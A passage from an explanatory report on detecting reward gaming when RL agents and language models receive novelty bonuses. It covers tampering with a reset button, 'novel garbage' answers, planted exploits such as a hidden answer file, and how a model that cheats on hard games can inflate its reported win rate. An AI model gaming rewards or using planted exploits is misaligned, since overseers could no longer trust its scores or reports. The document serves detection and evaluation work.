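The order reversed in the retest, with all three rewards from random search ahead of all three from CMA-ES. Luck in the search would explain why the CMA-ES rewards fell, but not why the random-search rewards rose, since those were also the best of 120. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have been easier or harder for some rewards, and that differences between processors added noise, but tested neither explanation.

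The retest scores were also slightly biased, because they were used to choose the final winner from each method. Metoyer then compared the two winners on a third set of seeds and found no significant difference on the tasks used in the search. The hospital could likewise keep some rare notes and seeds unused until it has chosen its bonus.

### Signs of gaming

The task score can show that a bonus failed without showing why. Records from training can help:

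| Sign | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| The bonus rises while the task score stays flat | The policy is pursuing the bonus instead of the task |
| The same paid event happens again and again | Farming or tampering |
| Answers become longer or less coherent | The policy is earning the bonus with strange wording |
| The gain vanishes with a different novelty signal | The gain depended on a quirk of the first signal |

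The bonus can rise early on without any gaming, while the agent is still looking for its first task reward. Nor does a steady bonus rule out gaming, since Metoyer's agents earned little more from their needs when the reset button ruined their learning.

When an event can happen repeatedly, designers need to compare its rate with the rate under random behaviour. Metoyer decided in advance to treat more than one press of the reset button per attempt as a sign of tampering. The agents pressed it over 40 times per attempt, but that was only 7.9% of their steps late in training, little more than half the rate of an agent choosing at random. The number of presses was therefore weak evidence of whether the agents were seeking out the button.

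The designers should also compare answer lengths on the same questions, since hard questions may call for longer answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong, even when the model had room to finish them. The designers should read some of the answers too. Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving the novelty bonus for wrong answers made training unstable, because the model could earn it with what they call "novel garbage".

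Changing the novelty signal is a useful test for gaming, but a smaller gain doesn't prove it. In *ExTra* (2026), a bonus for new meanings beat a bonus for new four-token sequences by 1 point in pass@1 and 5 points in pass@16, probably because new sequences may only be paraphrases. Punjwani and Goldblum replaced random network distillation with two other novelty signals. Average accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and stayed above that of the ordinary system, so their gain is less likely to have come from a fault in one signal.

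### Planting a new way to earn the bonus

A system may avoid gaming its bonus only because it never had an easy opportunity. The designers can test this by adding one and recording every time the system uses it. For example, in a separate copy of the training environment, they could give the hospital's program a command that erases the counts used to calculate its bonus.

They should then train four versions of the program, two with the bonus and two without. In each pair, one version has a working command and the other has a dummy command that does nothing. The dummy matters because any extra action gives the program more to learn. Metoyer used this control for the reset button. Late in training, agents pressed the working button on 7.9% of steps and the dummy on 0.004%.

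In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer. Their software detects each use automatically, so nobody has to judge what the model intended. They tested existing language models that they had not trained on a curiosity bonus, but their results can help in planning a test of models that are. Models often played several games before finding the file, and after using it once they almost always used it again, so a short test could miss the problem. Most models also used the exploits more in harder games, so the test should include rare and difficult cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same approach to tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

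Roth and colleagues report how often a model uses an exploit and how often it wins when it doesn't. The second figure can make a model that cheats mainly in hard games look better than it is, because it excludes the games in which the model cheats. Suppose a model wins 45 of 50 easy games without cheating and uses the exploit in all 50 hard ones. Its win rate in games without the exploit is 90%, but it has won only 45 of all 100 games without cheating.
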